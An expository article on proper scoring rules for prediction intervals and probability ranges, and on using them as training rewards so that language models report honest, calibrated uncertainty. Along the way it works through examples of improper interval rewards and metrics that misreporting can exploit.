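# Can training reward a model for honestly reporting ranges instead of single numbers?

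## What does it take for a reward to make honesty pay?

Forecasters often report an unknown as a range instead of a single number. A demographer may say there is a 90% chance that a city's population is between 10 and 15 million. A meteorologist may say the chance of rain tomorrow is between 50% and 70%. Language models can give ranges for both quantities and probabilities, and developers can train them with rewards that depend on how their answers compare with what turns out to be true. Whether such a reward can be highest for the honest range depends a good deal on which kind of range it is.

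### Two kinds of range

The demographer's range is a prediction interval, which is a range for an unknown quantity, given with the probability that the quantity lies inside it. The interval comes from a single probability distribution over all possible populations. If the demographer gives 5% probability to figures below 10 million and 5% to figures above 15 million, the interval's endpoints are the 5% and 95% quantiles of that distribution (a quantile is the value below which a given share of the probability lies). A later count of the inhabitants shows whether the population is inside the interval.

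The meteorologist's range is a probability range, which the literature calls an "imprecise probability" or a "credal set". *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) uses the same example. A forecaster with a precise belief says 60%, while one with little data and a coarse model of the atmosphere may only be able to say 50 to 70%. The second forecaster holds a set of distributions without weights for how likely each one is. With weights, the forecaster could average the figures into a single probability, which would be 60% if the weights were even.

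Someone might report a range because the evidence doesn't single out one number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of global temperature rising by more than four degrees by 2080. Perhaps the right degree of belief is 0.75, but it is hard to see what evidence could favour 0.75 over 0.75001. Another example is the economist Daniel Ellsberg's urn of 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The chance of drawing red is one third, and the chance of drawing blue is anywhere from zero to two thirds. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single set of probabilities fits both choices for someone who maximises expected winnings, since the first requires red to be likelier than blue and the second requires the reverse.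 The example isn't conclusive, because people may simply suspect that whoever offers the bet has an edge, and some experiments find the pattern less common than is often assumed. Still, it gives a concrete sense in which "somewhere from zero to two thirds" differs from "one third".

Another practical difference is that we can check a population figure against a census, but nobody observes a probability. If a model gives a 50 to 70% chance of rain tomorrow, we will see only whether it rains, and neither outcome falls inside or outside that range.

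### Scores and properness

A score, or scoring rule, is a formula that turns a report and the actual outcome into a reward or a penalty. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat it as a reward, so that high is good. They write $S(P,Q)$ for the average reward that a forecaster expects from reporting the distribution $P$ while believing $Q$. The score is proper if

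$$S(Q,Q) \ge S(P,Q) \quad \text{for every } P \text{ and } Q,$$

so that no other report has a better expected score than the honest one. It is strictly proper if equality holds only when $P = Q$, so that every other report does worse. Usage varies: Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, say "proper" where Gneiting and Raftery say "strictly proper", and so does *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024).

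Some scores don't penalize honesty but don't encourage it either. One example is a score that gives 1 point if the outcome the forecaster called most likely occurs, and 0 otherwise. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 60% expects 0.6 points from reporting either 60% or 99%, so training on this score wouldn't reward a model for choosing the honest report over the exaggerated one.

The standard example of a strictly proper score is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. In its simplest form it is a penalty, so low is good: code rain as 1 and no rain as 0, and charge the squared distance between the reported probability and the outcome. A forecaster who believes that rain has a 60% chance and reports $x$ expects to pay

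$$0.6(1-x)^2 + 0.4x^2.$$

At $x = 0.6$ the expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Reporting 0.5 raises it to 0.25, and reporting 1 raises it to 0.40. For a belief $p$, the expected penalty equals $p(1-p) + (x-p)^2$. The first term comes from the uncertainty of the weather and does not depend on the report, and the second is zero only at $x = p$.

If the penalty is the plain distance instead of its square, the expected penalty becomes $0.6(1-x) + 0.4x$, or $0.6 - 0.2x$. This falls as the report $x$ rises, so the best report is 1.0.

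| Reported chance of rain | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 (honest) | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 0.65 | 0.2425 | 0.47 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Under absolute error, the best report is 1.0 for any belief above one half and 0 for any belief below it. This flaw is hard to see from the formula, so intuition is a poor guide. Rewarding forecasters with the probability they gave to whatever happened has the same flaw, though it looks just as reasonable. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. An honest report scores 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54 on average, while a report of certain sun scores 0.70. Konek and Levinstein (2022) warn in *IP Scoring Rules* that a few "intuitive" scores for probability ranges are non-starters despite some nice properties, and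 compare them to the absolute-error score.

A graph shows what separates formulas that reward honesty from those that don't. For a fixed report $x$, the expected Brier penalty is a straight line as the belief $p$ varies. The expected penalty for honest reports, $p(1-p)$, is an arch. Each line touches the arch where the belief equals the report and lies above it everywhere else. Gneiting and Raftery give a rigorous version of a result that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1971. They prove that, apart from some irregular cases, strictly proper scores are exactly those built this way from a strictly curved function and its supporting lines, so there are as many of these scores as there are such curves. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome, is another example.

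All of this assumes a reporter who maximises the expected score. A risk-averse reporter may not report honestly. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives the example of an analyst with a belief of 0.75. If the analyst dislikes risk enough, they will report 0.5, because that scores 75 for certain, while the honest report scores either 93.75 or 43.75.

A prediction interval fits this scheme easily. The demographer has one distribution, so every interval has one expected score, and the interval score, which penalizes both width and misses, gives the honest interval the lowest expected penalty. A probability range is harder to score because the meteorologist has no single probability for calculating the expected penalty. Suppose the meteorologist must report either 0.55 or 0.65 under the Brier score. If the chance of rain is 50%, 0.55 has the lower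 expected penalty, but if it is 70%, 0.65 does. The meteorologist's range includes both chances, so it doesn't determine which report is better. Letting the meteorologist report a range does not solve the problem, because several theorems show that no ordinary score makes the honest range the unique best report.

### From a score to a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, a program computes a reward for it, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make well-rewarded outputs more likely. Training aims to increase the average reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) expresses this average as the expected reward over a set of questions with known answers and the model's outputs for those questions. Any score can serve as the reward, with a minus sign in front if it is a penalty.

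The usual reward for training models to reason is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose that the model also writes a confidence figure with its answer (verbalized confidence). The usual reward ignores the figure, so training puts no pressure on it to be accurate. Meanwhile a wild guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 on average, and "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing pays. Damani and colleagues subtract a Brier penalty:

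$$R = c - (q - c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $q$ is the stated confidence. High is good. An answer with a 60% chance of being right now earns 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36 on average if the model states 0.6, and only 0.6 − 0.40 = 0.20 if it states 1.0.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each reward on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.37 with the right-or-wrong reward and 0.03 with the combined one, at nearly the same accuracy (63.0% and 62.1%). On six datasets that neither model had trained on, the gaps were 0.46 and 0.21. The combined reward clearly brings stated confidence closer to actual accuracy, but it leaves a much larger gap on datasets outside training.

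Sometimes the report is the model's own probability for each option in a list, with no confidence figure in words. A right-or-wrong reward then does active harm. If the model picks option $a$ with probability $p_a$, its average reward is the probability that it gives to the right option, which is the same tempting scheme that made "certain sun" the best weather report. Training pushes all the probability onto the likeliest option. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a small repair, which is to pay $c_a - p_a$ for the chosen option instead of $c_a$, where $c_a$ is 1 if that option is right. REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, moves the parameters on average in the direction

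$$\sum_a (c_a - p_a)\,\nabla p_a = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nabla \sum_a (c_a - p_a)^2,$$

where $\nabla$ stands for the direction of steepest increase. The right-hand side is half the downhill direction of the Brier score. Subtracting $p_a$ turns a reward for overconfidence into a strictly proper score.

Training a model with the Brier score differs from paying a human forecaster by it. The forecaster has a belief, works out the expected penalty under that belief, and finds that honesty is best. A training algorithm has no access to beliefs and averages scores that depend only on the report and the actual outcome. If a model writes "60%" on a class of questions and turns out to be right on 80% of them, the reward pushes the figure towards 80%, whatever the model's internal state supported beforehand. Training therefore favours the report that scores best on average, whether or not the model "believes"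 it in any sense. Damani and colleagues point out that a written answer is simply right or wrong, and that a probability like 60% describes a predictor with limited information or computing power.

### Calibrated, informative, honest

The meteorologist Allan Murphy's *What is a good forecast?* (1993) distinguishes a forecast's consistency with the forecaster's own judgment, its match with the observations, and its value to users. This distinction carries over to models. For ranges, calibration, informativeness, and honesty are separate properties. A report is calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. For prediction intervals, this means that 90% intervals should have 90% coverage, where coverage is the share of questions on which the truth falls inside the interval. A range is informative if it is narrow. A report is honest if it matches what the internal state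 of the forecaster or model supports.

A simulation in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) shows that two forecasters' intervals can have the same coverage but different widths. Each day a number $\mu$ sums up the state of the atmosphere, and the outcome follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster sees $\mu$ and reports exactly that distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignores $\mu$ and always reports the long-run distribution, a normal with mean 0 and variance 2. Both forecasters' 90% intervals have 90% coverage, but the ideal forecaster's are about 3.3 units wide and the climatological forecaster's about 4.7.

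The third forecaster, called "unfocused", sees $\mu$ and so could report the right distribution, but blends it half and half with a copy shifted one unit up or down at random. Over 10,000 simulated days, this forecaster passes the standard calibration check as well as the ideal forecaster does, so good coverage is weak evidence of honesty. Under a strictly proper score, however, the blended report has a worse expected score each day than the true distribution.

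The same holds for single probabilities. Suppose a model's internal state supports 90% confidence on half of its questions and 30% on the other half, and it is right at those rates. Answering "60%" every time would be perfectly calibrated, but the average Brier score would be 0.24, compared with 0.15 for the honest answers (lower is better). Honesty doesn't guarantee calibration either, since a model can faithfully report an internal state that is wrong.

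These properties are harder to combine for probability ranges. The range "between 0 and 100%" is consistent with any observed frequency but gives no information. Narrowing a range improves it only as far as the evidence supports, so an honest range may have to be wide.

Testing a language model's honesty requires some measure of its internal state. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses "faithful calibration" to mean agreement between the confidence a model's wording conveys and its intrinsic confidence, as opposed to agreement with the facts. The measure is 1 minus the average gap between these two confidence levels over the statements in a response.

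A trained forecaster can show one of the two kinds of agreement without the other. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) examines a language model that its developers had trained by reinforcement learning to forecast news events. When the model stated a confidence of 0.93, it was right 70% of the time. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, had an average calibration error of 0.044, against 0.093 for the stated figures. But Sarfati and colleagues fitted the probe to actual outcomes, and it was no better than the stated figures at telling right answers from wrong ones. Rescaling the stated figures against the same outcomes might have done as well, so the comparison is not enough to show that the model's internal confidence was more accurate than its stated confidence.

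Their results on another model, GLM-4.5-Air, are harder to dismiss. A probe gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher figure than a randomly chosen wrong one 78% of the time, compared with 69% for the stated confidence, and rescaling the stated confidence can't improve how it orders answers. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from an intervention, in which reading a model's internal estimate of accuracy and steering the stated figure to match it improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. So the internal state of at least some models contains usable information about the chance of being right that the stated number leaves out.

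## Which reward makes an honest interval for a quantity the best answer?

The endpoints of the demographer's interval, 10 and 15 million, are the 5% and 95% quantiles of one distribution. If a score makes the honest quantile the best report, scoring each endpoint with it and adding the two penalties makes the honest interval the best report.

### One quantile

The pinball loss is such a score. Let $\tau$ be the level of the quantile (0.95 for the demographer's upper endpoint), $r$ the report and $y$ the true value. The loss is a penalty, so low is good:

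$$L_\tau(r,y) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-r) & \text{if } y \ge r,\\ (1-\tau)\,(r-y) & \text{if } y < r. \end{cases}$$

The penalty grows with the distance between the report and the truth, but at a different rate on each side. For the 95% quantile, the penalty is 0.95 per unit when the truth is above the report and 0.05 per unit when it is below.

Suppose the reporter's belief has density $f$, and write $F(r)$ for the probability that the quantity lies below $r$. The expected loss is

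$$\tau\int_r^{\infty}(y-r)f(y)\,dy \;+\; (1-\tau)\int_{-\infty}^{r}(r-y)f(y)\,dy.$$

Raising $r$ slightly brings the report closer to every value above it, which saves $\tau$ per unit with probability $1-F(r)$. It also takes the report further from every value below it, which costs $1-\tau$ per unit with probability $F(r)$. The derivative of the expected loss is therefore

$$-\tau\,(1-F(r)) + (1-\tau)\,F(r) = F(r)-\tau.$$

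This is negative when $F(r)$ is less than $\tau$, zero when they are equal, and positive when $F(r)$ is greater. So the expected loss falls until the report reaches the true quantile, then rises.

The demographer thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth is above 15 million. Raising a report of 15 million by one person removes, on average, 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 of the penalty for being too low and adds 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 to the penalty for being too high, so the average total stays the same. Suppose the chance that the truth is above 14 million is 10%. Raising a report of 14 million by one person removes 0.095 and adds 0.045, so a higher report is better. Because the penalty per unit is 19 times as large for being too low as for being too high, the best report is the number that the truth is 19 times as likely to be below as above.

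When $\tau$ is one half, the two rates are equal, the loss is half the absolute error, and the best report is the median. Absolute error therefore fails as a score for the chance of rain. If rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0, a forecaster who gives rain a 60% chance has a median of 1, so absolute error rewards reporting 1 instead of the probability, 0.6.

The same balance appears in training, even though the calculation doesn't use the model's beliefs. Suppose a network outputs the 95% quantile as a number and learns by gradient descent on the pinball loss. Each update raises the output with a gradient of size 0.95 if the truth is higher, or lowers it with a gradient of size 0.05 if the truth is lower. Over many similar questions, these updates cancel out once the truth falls below the output 95% of the time. A language model that writes its endpoints as text learns from the score as a reward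 instead, but the same endpoints earn the best average score.

*Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) calls a quantile elicitable, which means that some score makes its true value the unique best report. Reports can tie if the belief leaves a gap. If a quantity is equally likely to be 10 or 20, every number from 10 to 20 is a median and has the same expected loss. The pinball loss is one of many scores that work. We can apply any strictly increasing function to both the report and the truth before measuring the distance, and the honest quantile remains the best report. Gneiting and Raftery proved that this family is proper, which settled an open question about whether the linear version was the only proper score for quantiles.

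### From two quantiles to an interval

Take an interval from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the truth with probability $1-\alpha$, with the remaining probability split evenly between the two sides. Its endpoints are the quantiles at levels $\alpha/2$ and $1-\alpha/2$, so we add the pinball losses at those levels. If the truth lies inside, the lower endpoint costs $(\alpha/2)(y-l)$ and the upper endpoint costs $(\alpha/2)(u-y)$. The sum is $(\alpha/2)(u-l)$, which does not depend on where inside the interval the truth lies. If the truth lies outside, the sum is the same amount plus the distance from the truth to the nearer endpoint. Multiplying everything by $2/\alpha$ gives the interval score:

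$$S_\alpha(l,u;y) = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf{1}\{y<l\} + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf{1}\{y>u\},$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Low is good. The score also goes by the name of the statistician Robert Winkler, who studied it in 1972. Gneiting and Raftery, whose paper came out in a journal in 2007, trace it back to Winkler and to work by Dunsmore in 1968, and derive it from the scores for quantiles.

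Each unit by which the truth falls outside the interval adds $2/\alpha$ to the penalty. This factor is 4 for a 50% interval, 10 for an 80% interval, 20 for a 90% interval and 200 for a 99% interval. Moving an endpoint outward by one unit always adds 1 to the penalty, but removes $2/\alpha$ whenever the truth lies beyond that endpoint. The two effects balance on average when the truth lies beyond the endpoint with probability $\alpha/2$, which is the intended probability of a miss on each side.

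In 1995 Hamill and Wilks used an equivalent score for 50% intervals and remarked that a strategy for gaming it "was not obvious". Gneiting and Raftery point out that no such strategy exists, because the score is proper.

Other proper scores exist for the same interval, because we can again transform the endpoints and the truth by increasing functions. Brehmer and Gneiting show that Winkler's score is the only one that meets two requirements, apart from rescaling it or adding a term that doesn't depend on the report. The score must penalize misses above and below equally, and the penalty must stay the same when we add a constant to the endpoints and the truth. If the score is smooth enough, we can replace the second requirement and instead require that a change of units only rescale the penalty. These requirements are reasonable for many purposes, although the one about adding a constant is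 a poor fit when the quantities differ enormously in size.

### A worked example

Suppose a quantity is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and we ask for an 80% interval. Then $\alpha$ is 0.2, and each unit by which the interval misses the truth adds 10 to the penalty. The honest interval runs from 10 to 90, so its width is 80. The truth has a 10% chance of falling below 10, and is then 5 units from the interval on average. The same is true above 90. The expected penalty from misses is therefore 10 × (0.1 × 5 + 0.1 × 5) = 10, and adding the width gives a total expected penalty of 90.

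| Interval | Chance of containing the truth | Width | Expected charge for misses | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 (vacuous) | 100% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 5 to 95 | 90% | 90 | 2.5 | 92.5 |
| 10 to 90 (honest) | 80% | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| 20 to 80 | 60% | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| 25 to 75 (overconfident) | 50% | 50 | 62.5 | 112.5 |
| 0 to 80 (lopsided) | 80% | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The vacuous interval always contains the true value, but it scores worse than the honest one because it is wider. The overconfident interval is 30 units narrower than the honest one, but its penalty for misses is 52.5 higher. The lopsided interval from 0 to 80 has the same width and coverage as the honest one, but its total penalty is 10 higher because all of its misses are on one side, which makes them larger on average. "Honest" here means reporting the two quantiles that the score rewards, and an interval can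 have the right coverage without doing that.

The interval score makes the honest interval optimal, but it penalises small departures from honesty so lightly that a training run needs many questions to correct them. For intervals centred on 50 that leave out $a$ units at each end, the expected penalty is $90 + (a-10)^2/10$. A model that reports a 90% interval when asked for an 80% one sets $a$ to 5, which raises its expected penalty only from 90 to 92.5. On a single question, the penalty for the honest interval can be anything from 80 to 180. Even if we score both intervals on the same questions, it takes about 180 questions before the expected gap between them is twice its standard error.

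It might seem simpler to check coverage and then prefer the narrower intervals. Gneiting and Raftery report a simulation that shows why that can go wrong. They generated a long series in which each new value is half the previous one plus random noise, and the noise is more spread out on some days than others, in a way that the previous value reveals. They compared three methods of issuing 95% intervals, over 100,000 forecasts each:

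| Method | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quantiles given the previous value | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| Long-run quantiles, ignoring the previous value | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Narrowest average width that keeps 95% coverage | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

If we judge methods by coverage and average width, the narrowest one wins. On the days when the noise is most spread out, its interval shrinks to a single point, which greatly reduces the average width but almost guarantees a miss on those days. The interval score penalizes misses by their size, so it ranks the true quantiles above this method.

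### Questions of very different sizes

The interval score is in the units of the quantity, so when we average it over unlike questions, those with the largest numbers can dominate. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests language models on 1,000 forecasting questions whose answers range from fractions to figures above 100,000. One is about the confirmed death toll of the Air India Flight 171 crash, which was 260. Suppose a model gives a 90% interval of 100 to 150 for this death toll, and one of 10 to 15 million for the population of a city that has 16 million people. The penalty for the death toll is 50 + 20 × 110 = 2,250. The penalty for the population is 5 million + 20 × 1 million = 25 million. The model was much further off on the crash in relative terms, yet the crash makes up less than a ten-thousandth of the total penalty. If we count the population in millions, its penalty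 drops to 25 and the crash makes up about 99% of the total.

Real forecasts show the same pattern. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, studied forecasts of Covid cases and deaths in 32 European locations. For forecasts of cases two weeks ahead, penalties grew roughly as the predicted number to the power 0.88, so a prediction a thousand times larger came with a penalty more than 400 times larger.

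The usual remedy is to apply the interval score to the logarithms of the endpoints and the truth. The width becomes $\log u - \log l$, or $\log(u/l)$, and the distance of a miss also becomes the logarithm of a ratio. In the example, the penalty is now 0.41 + 20 × 0.065, or about 1.7, for the population forecast and 0.41 + 20 × 0.55, or about 11.4, for the crash forecast. Changing the units no longer affects the penalty, because it multiplies the endpoints and the truth by the same factor and so leaves their ratios unchanged. Qin and Andriushchenko's two main measures are coverage and the average of this penalty.

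The logarithmic version stays proper because the logarithm is strictly increasing. If 5% of the probability lies below 10 million, then 5% lies below $\log(10\text{ million})$ on the logarithmic scale. An honest reporter who works in logarithms therefore gives the logarithms of the same two endpoints. This wouldn't work for a mean, since the average of the logarithms isn't the logarithm of the average. Bosse and colleagues describe the step as a redefinition of the forecasting target, and it is safe if the transformation doesn't depend on the forecast or on anything unknown when the forecast is made. The logarithm has to be applied before scoring, because taking the logarithm of the finished penalty gives an improper score. If a belief has such a heavy tail that its mean is infinite, the plain interval score can have an infinite expected penalty for every report, while the logarithmic version's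 expected penalty may still be finite.

Another way to work on a logarithmic scale is to ask for the exponent directly. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked language models estimation questions, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, with answers given as exponents of ten (here 13). They applied the interval score to the exponents. At the 99% level, missing by one power of ten adds 200 to the penalty. An interval from −100 to 100, which covers every answer the benchmark allows, also has a penalty of 200. The three small commercial models they tested had average penalties between 238 and 322 at this level, so each would have scored better by always giving that uninformative interval.

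Logarithms are undefined for zero and negative numbers. A company's profit, a temperature in Celsius or a city's net migration can be negative, and a count of new cases can be zero. Even if the true value turns out to be positive, an honest lower endpoint of zero makes the interval infinitely wide on the logarithmic scale. The common fix for zeros is to add a small constant $a$ to everything first. The function $\log(x+a)$ is still strictly increasing, so the score is still proper, but the choice of $a$ changes how much each question counts. Bosse and colleagues give the rule of thumb that the constant makes little difference once $x$ is more than 5 times $a$. They used $a = 1$. With $a = 0.001$, the smallest locations had the most weight, and with a very large $a$, the result was close to using no logarithm. Quantities that can be negative need a different increasing function, such as the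 cube root.

A reporter who knows the right quantiles would give the same interval on either scale. The choice matters for a model that can't get every question right, because training will mostly reduce the errors with the largest penalties. The plain scale penalizes a forecaster of epidemics most for overshooting at a peak. The logarithmic scale gives a relatively larger penalty for failing to predict a rise while numbers are still low. Some epidemiologists prefer the plain scale because it gives more weight to the places and weeks with the most cases, so the logarithmic scale isn't automatically better.

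### Many quantiles, or the whole distribution

An interval leaves out most of what a forecaster believes. Someone who thinks all values from 0 to 100 are equally likely and someone who expects a value close to either 10 or 90 could both report 10 to 90, and they would receive the same penalty whatever happened. *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment* (Lindgren, 2026) classifies this kind of score as proper but not strictly proper for whole distributions, because it targets only certain features of them.

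The natural extension is to ask for more quantiles. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which gathered epidemic forecasts from many research teams in the United States, asked for 23, consisting of the median and the endpoints of eleven central intervals with levels from 10% to 98%. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain how to combine the scores. They multiply each interval score by $\alpha/2$, which turns it back into the sum of two pinball losses, add half the absolute error of the median, and average. Any such sum with non-negative weights is proper, since the honest report minimises the expected value of each term.

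With more and more evenly spaced quantiles, this average approaches the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits it to Matheson and Winkler in 1976. It takes a whole distribution, given by its cumulative probabilities $F(x)$, and low is good in this form:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}\bigr)^2\,dx.$$

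For each threshold $x$, the forecaster gives a probability $F(x)$ that the quantity is at most $x$. The Brier score for that yes-or-no question is the squared difference between $F(x)$ and the outcome, which is 1 if the true value is at most $x$ and 0 otherwise. The CRPS adds up these Brier scores over all thresholds. It is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean.

For the quantity that is uniform on 0 to 100, the honest distribution has an expected CRPS of 16.7. A uniform distribution over 25 to 75 has an expected CRPS of 18.75, and a forecast that puts all its probability on 50 has 25. When the forecast is a single number, the CRPS equals the absolute error, which makes the penalty easy to interpret.

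The logarithmic score can also be used for a whole distribution, but it doesn't account for how close the rest of the probability was to the true value. Bracher and colleagues compare a forecast centred on about 60 cases with a narrower one centred on about 80, when the truth is 190. The first gets a better logarithmic score because it gave slightly more probability to 190. Under their combination of interval scores, the narrower forecast does better because its quantiles are generally closer to 190. That ranking seems more useful for planning hospital beds, though the logarithmic score may suit cases where a single badly misguided forecast would have severe consequences.

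### Doubt about the distribution itself

Under all these scores, a reporter with one distribution does best by reporting honestly. The interval score rewards honest reports of two of the distribution's quantiles, and the CRPS rewards honest reports of all of them. A model that is unsure which of several distributions is right, but has weights for them, can report the quantiles of their weighted average. This uncertainty may widen the interval, but the score doesn't reward reporting it separately.

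Ellsberg's urn shows the difference. Suppose we ask Ana and Ben for an 80% interval for the number of blue marbles among the 60 that are blue or yellow, a quantity anyone can check by opening the urn. Ana watched someone choose the number by a fair draw from 0 to 60, while Ben has no idea how it came about. Ana's 10% and 90% quantiles are 6 and 54, so she reports 6 to 54. If Ben treats all the numbers as equally likely, he reports the same interval and always gets the same penalty as Ana.

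If Ben refuses to assign probabilities to the numbers, he has no expected penalty to minimise, like the meteorologist with a range of probabilities. Reporting 0 to 60 guarantees a penalty of 60. Reporting 6 to 54 gives a penalty of 48 if the number lies inside that interval and a larger one if it lies outside, up to 108 if the number is 0 or 60. He could widen his interval to express his doubt, but someone with a definite distribution that puts more weight on the extremes would report the same interval.

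## Which interval rewards can be gamed, and which intervals can no reward elicit?

The interval score makes an honest report of two quantiles the best answer. With simpler rewards, a model can earn more by misreporting. Examples include rewarding how often the intervals contain the truth, or giving a point for each hit and subtracting a penalty for width. For some kinds of interval, including the shortest one with 90% coverage, no score makes the honest report the best one across the range of beliefs that come up in practice.

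### Coverage and average width

If a developer rewards a model for keeping the coverage of its 90% intervals close to 90%, the model can reach exactly 90% without using any information about the questions. It can give an unlimited interval on nine questions out of ten and an empty one on the tenth. *Confidence intervals* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, describes the same trick with a 20-sided die. Reporting the empty set on a roll of 20 and the whole number line on any other roll gives an exact 95% confidence interval for any quantity, without any data.

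Rewarding every interval that contains the truth can be gamed, because the widest interval always wins. Schlag and van der Weele (2015), in *A method to elicit beliefs as most likely intervals*, point out that some experimenters have paid people this way. Others paid people for correctly estimating how many of their own earlier intervals had contained the truth. That is also easy to game, since someone can give ten absurdly wide intervals and then say that all ten contained the truth.

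Researchers usually judge intervals by average width as well as coverage in conformal prediction, a family of methods that set the width of a model's intervals from its errors on held-out data. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a random draw can make a method look better on this test. In its example, 60% of patients recover within 4 years of treatment and 80% within 5. Alice tells every patient "0 to 4 years". Bob tells three quarters of his patients "0 to 5 years" and tells the rest, whom he picks at random, that they will recover immediately, which is an interval of zero width. Both doctors have 60% coverage, but Bob's intervals average only 3.75 years wide, compared with 4 for Alice's.

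Min and colleagues tried the trick on ten datasets at the 90% level, and it shortened the average interval on nine of them, by 5% or less, but they had deliberately biased the data to imitate a badly fitted model. The trick shortens the average only if the width grows slowly enough as the required coverage rises. With a normally distributed belief, the width grows too fast. Replacing 5% of the intervals with single points means widening the others to about 94.7% coverage, which raises the average width from 3.29 to 3.68 standard deviations.

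The interval score penalizes this kind of mixing too. For the quantity that is uniform on 0 to 100, a model could report the whole range 80% of the time and the single point 50 the other 20%. Its coverage would be 80% and its average width 80, the same as for the honest interval from 10 to 90, but its average penalty would be 130 instead of 90.

### A flawed criterion in energy forecasting

A score that combined coverage and width in an improper way made it into published research. The engineer Abbas Khosravi and co-authors proposed the "coverage width-based criterion" and used it both to tune and to compare forecasts of electricity demand, electricity prices and wind power. Low is good. If $\bar w$ is the average width, $1-\alpha$ the target coverage, $b$ the actual coverage and $\eta$ a positive constant, the criterion is

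$$\mathrm{CWC} = \bar w\,\bigl(1 + \mathbf{1}\{b < 1-\alpha\}\; e^{\eta\,(1-\alpha-b)}\bigr).$$

A method that reaches the target receives a penalty equal to its average width. If it falls just short, the penalty is about twice its width, and the multiplier grows exponentially as the shortfall increases.

Pinson and Tastu (2014), in *Discussion of "Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts"*, showed that penalizing only the average width of intervals, once they reach the target coverage, rewards bad forecasts. They took a quantity between 0 and 1 that is most likely to be near either end. Its true 5% and 95% quantiles are 0.017 and 0.983, so the ideal forecaster's penalty is 0.966. A forecaster who reports the whole range 90% of the time and a single point otherwise gets a penalty of only 0.9, even though these forecasts contain no information.

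Their example depends on the unusual shape of the distribution, since random mixing of this kind scores worse with a normal one. But the criterion also has a flaw that doesn't depend on shape. It multiplies everything by the average width, so a method that always reports a single point gets a penalty of zero, the lowest possible, however poor its coverage. In *Closure to the Discussion*, Khosravi and Nahavandi (2014) replied briefly, discussing alternatives to the criterion and how it had affected their published intervals. None of this proves that their networks exploited the flaw, but it does mean that a better value of the criterion is not evidence of a better forecast, which undermines the comparisons in those papers.

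### A point for a hit, minus the width

Another natural reward gives one point if the interval contains the truth and subtracts $c$ times the width:

$$R = \mathbf{1}\{l \le y \le u\} - c\,(u-l).$$

High is good. A reporter whose belief has density $f$ and cumulative probabilities $F$ expects $F(u)-F(l)-c(u-l)$. Moving the upper endpoint outward by a small step raises the chance of a hit by $f(u)$ per unit and costs $c$ per unit, so it pays to keep going while the density is above $c$ and to stop when it falls to $c$. The same holds at the lower end. For a belief with a single peak, the best interval therefore ends where the density equals $c$. For a normal belief with standard deviation $\sigma$, it extends

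$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1}{c\,\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}}$$

on each side of the mean, as long as the peak of the density is above $c$. If the peak is lower than that, no width is worth paying for.

With $c = 0.1$, the results are:

| Standard deviation of the belief | Width of the best-paid interval | Its coverage | Width of the honest 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 90% | 3.3 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 76% | 6.6 |
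| 3 | 4.5 | 55% | 9.9 |
| 5 | 0 | 0% | 16.4 |

This reward appears to work well in tests on questions with a standard deviation near 1, but on harder questions the coverage falls. From a standard deviation of about 4 upwards, a single point gets the highest average reward. At 5, the honest 90% interval gets −0.74 on average, while a point gets zero. A model trained on this reward would learn to give its narrowest answers to the questions where its uncertainty is greatest.

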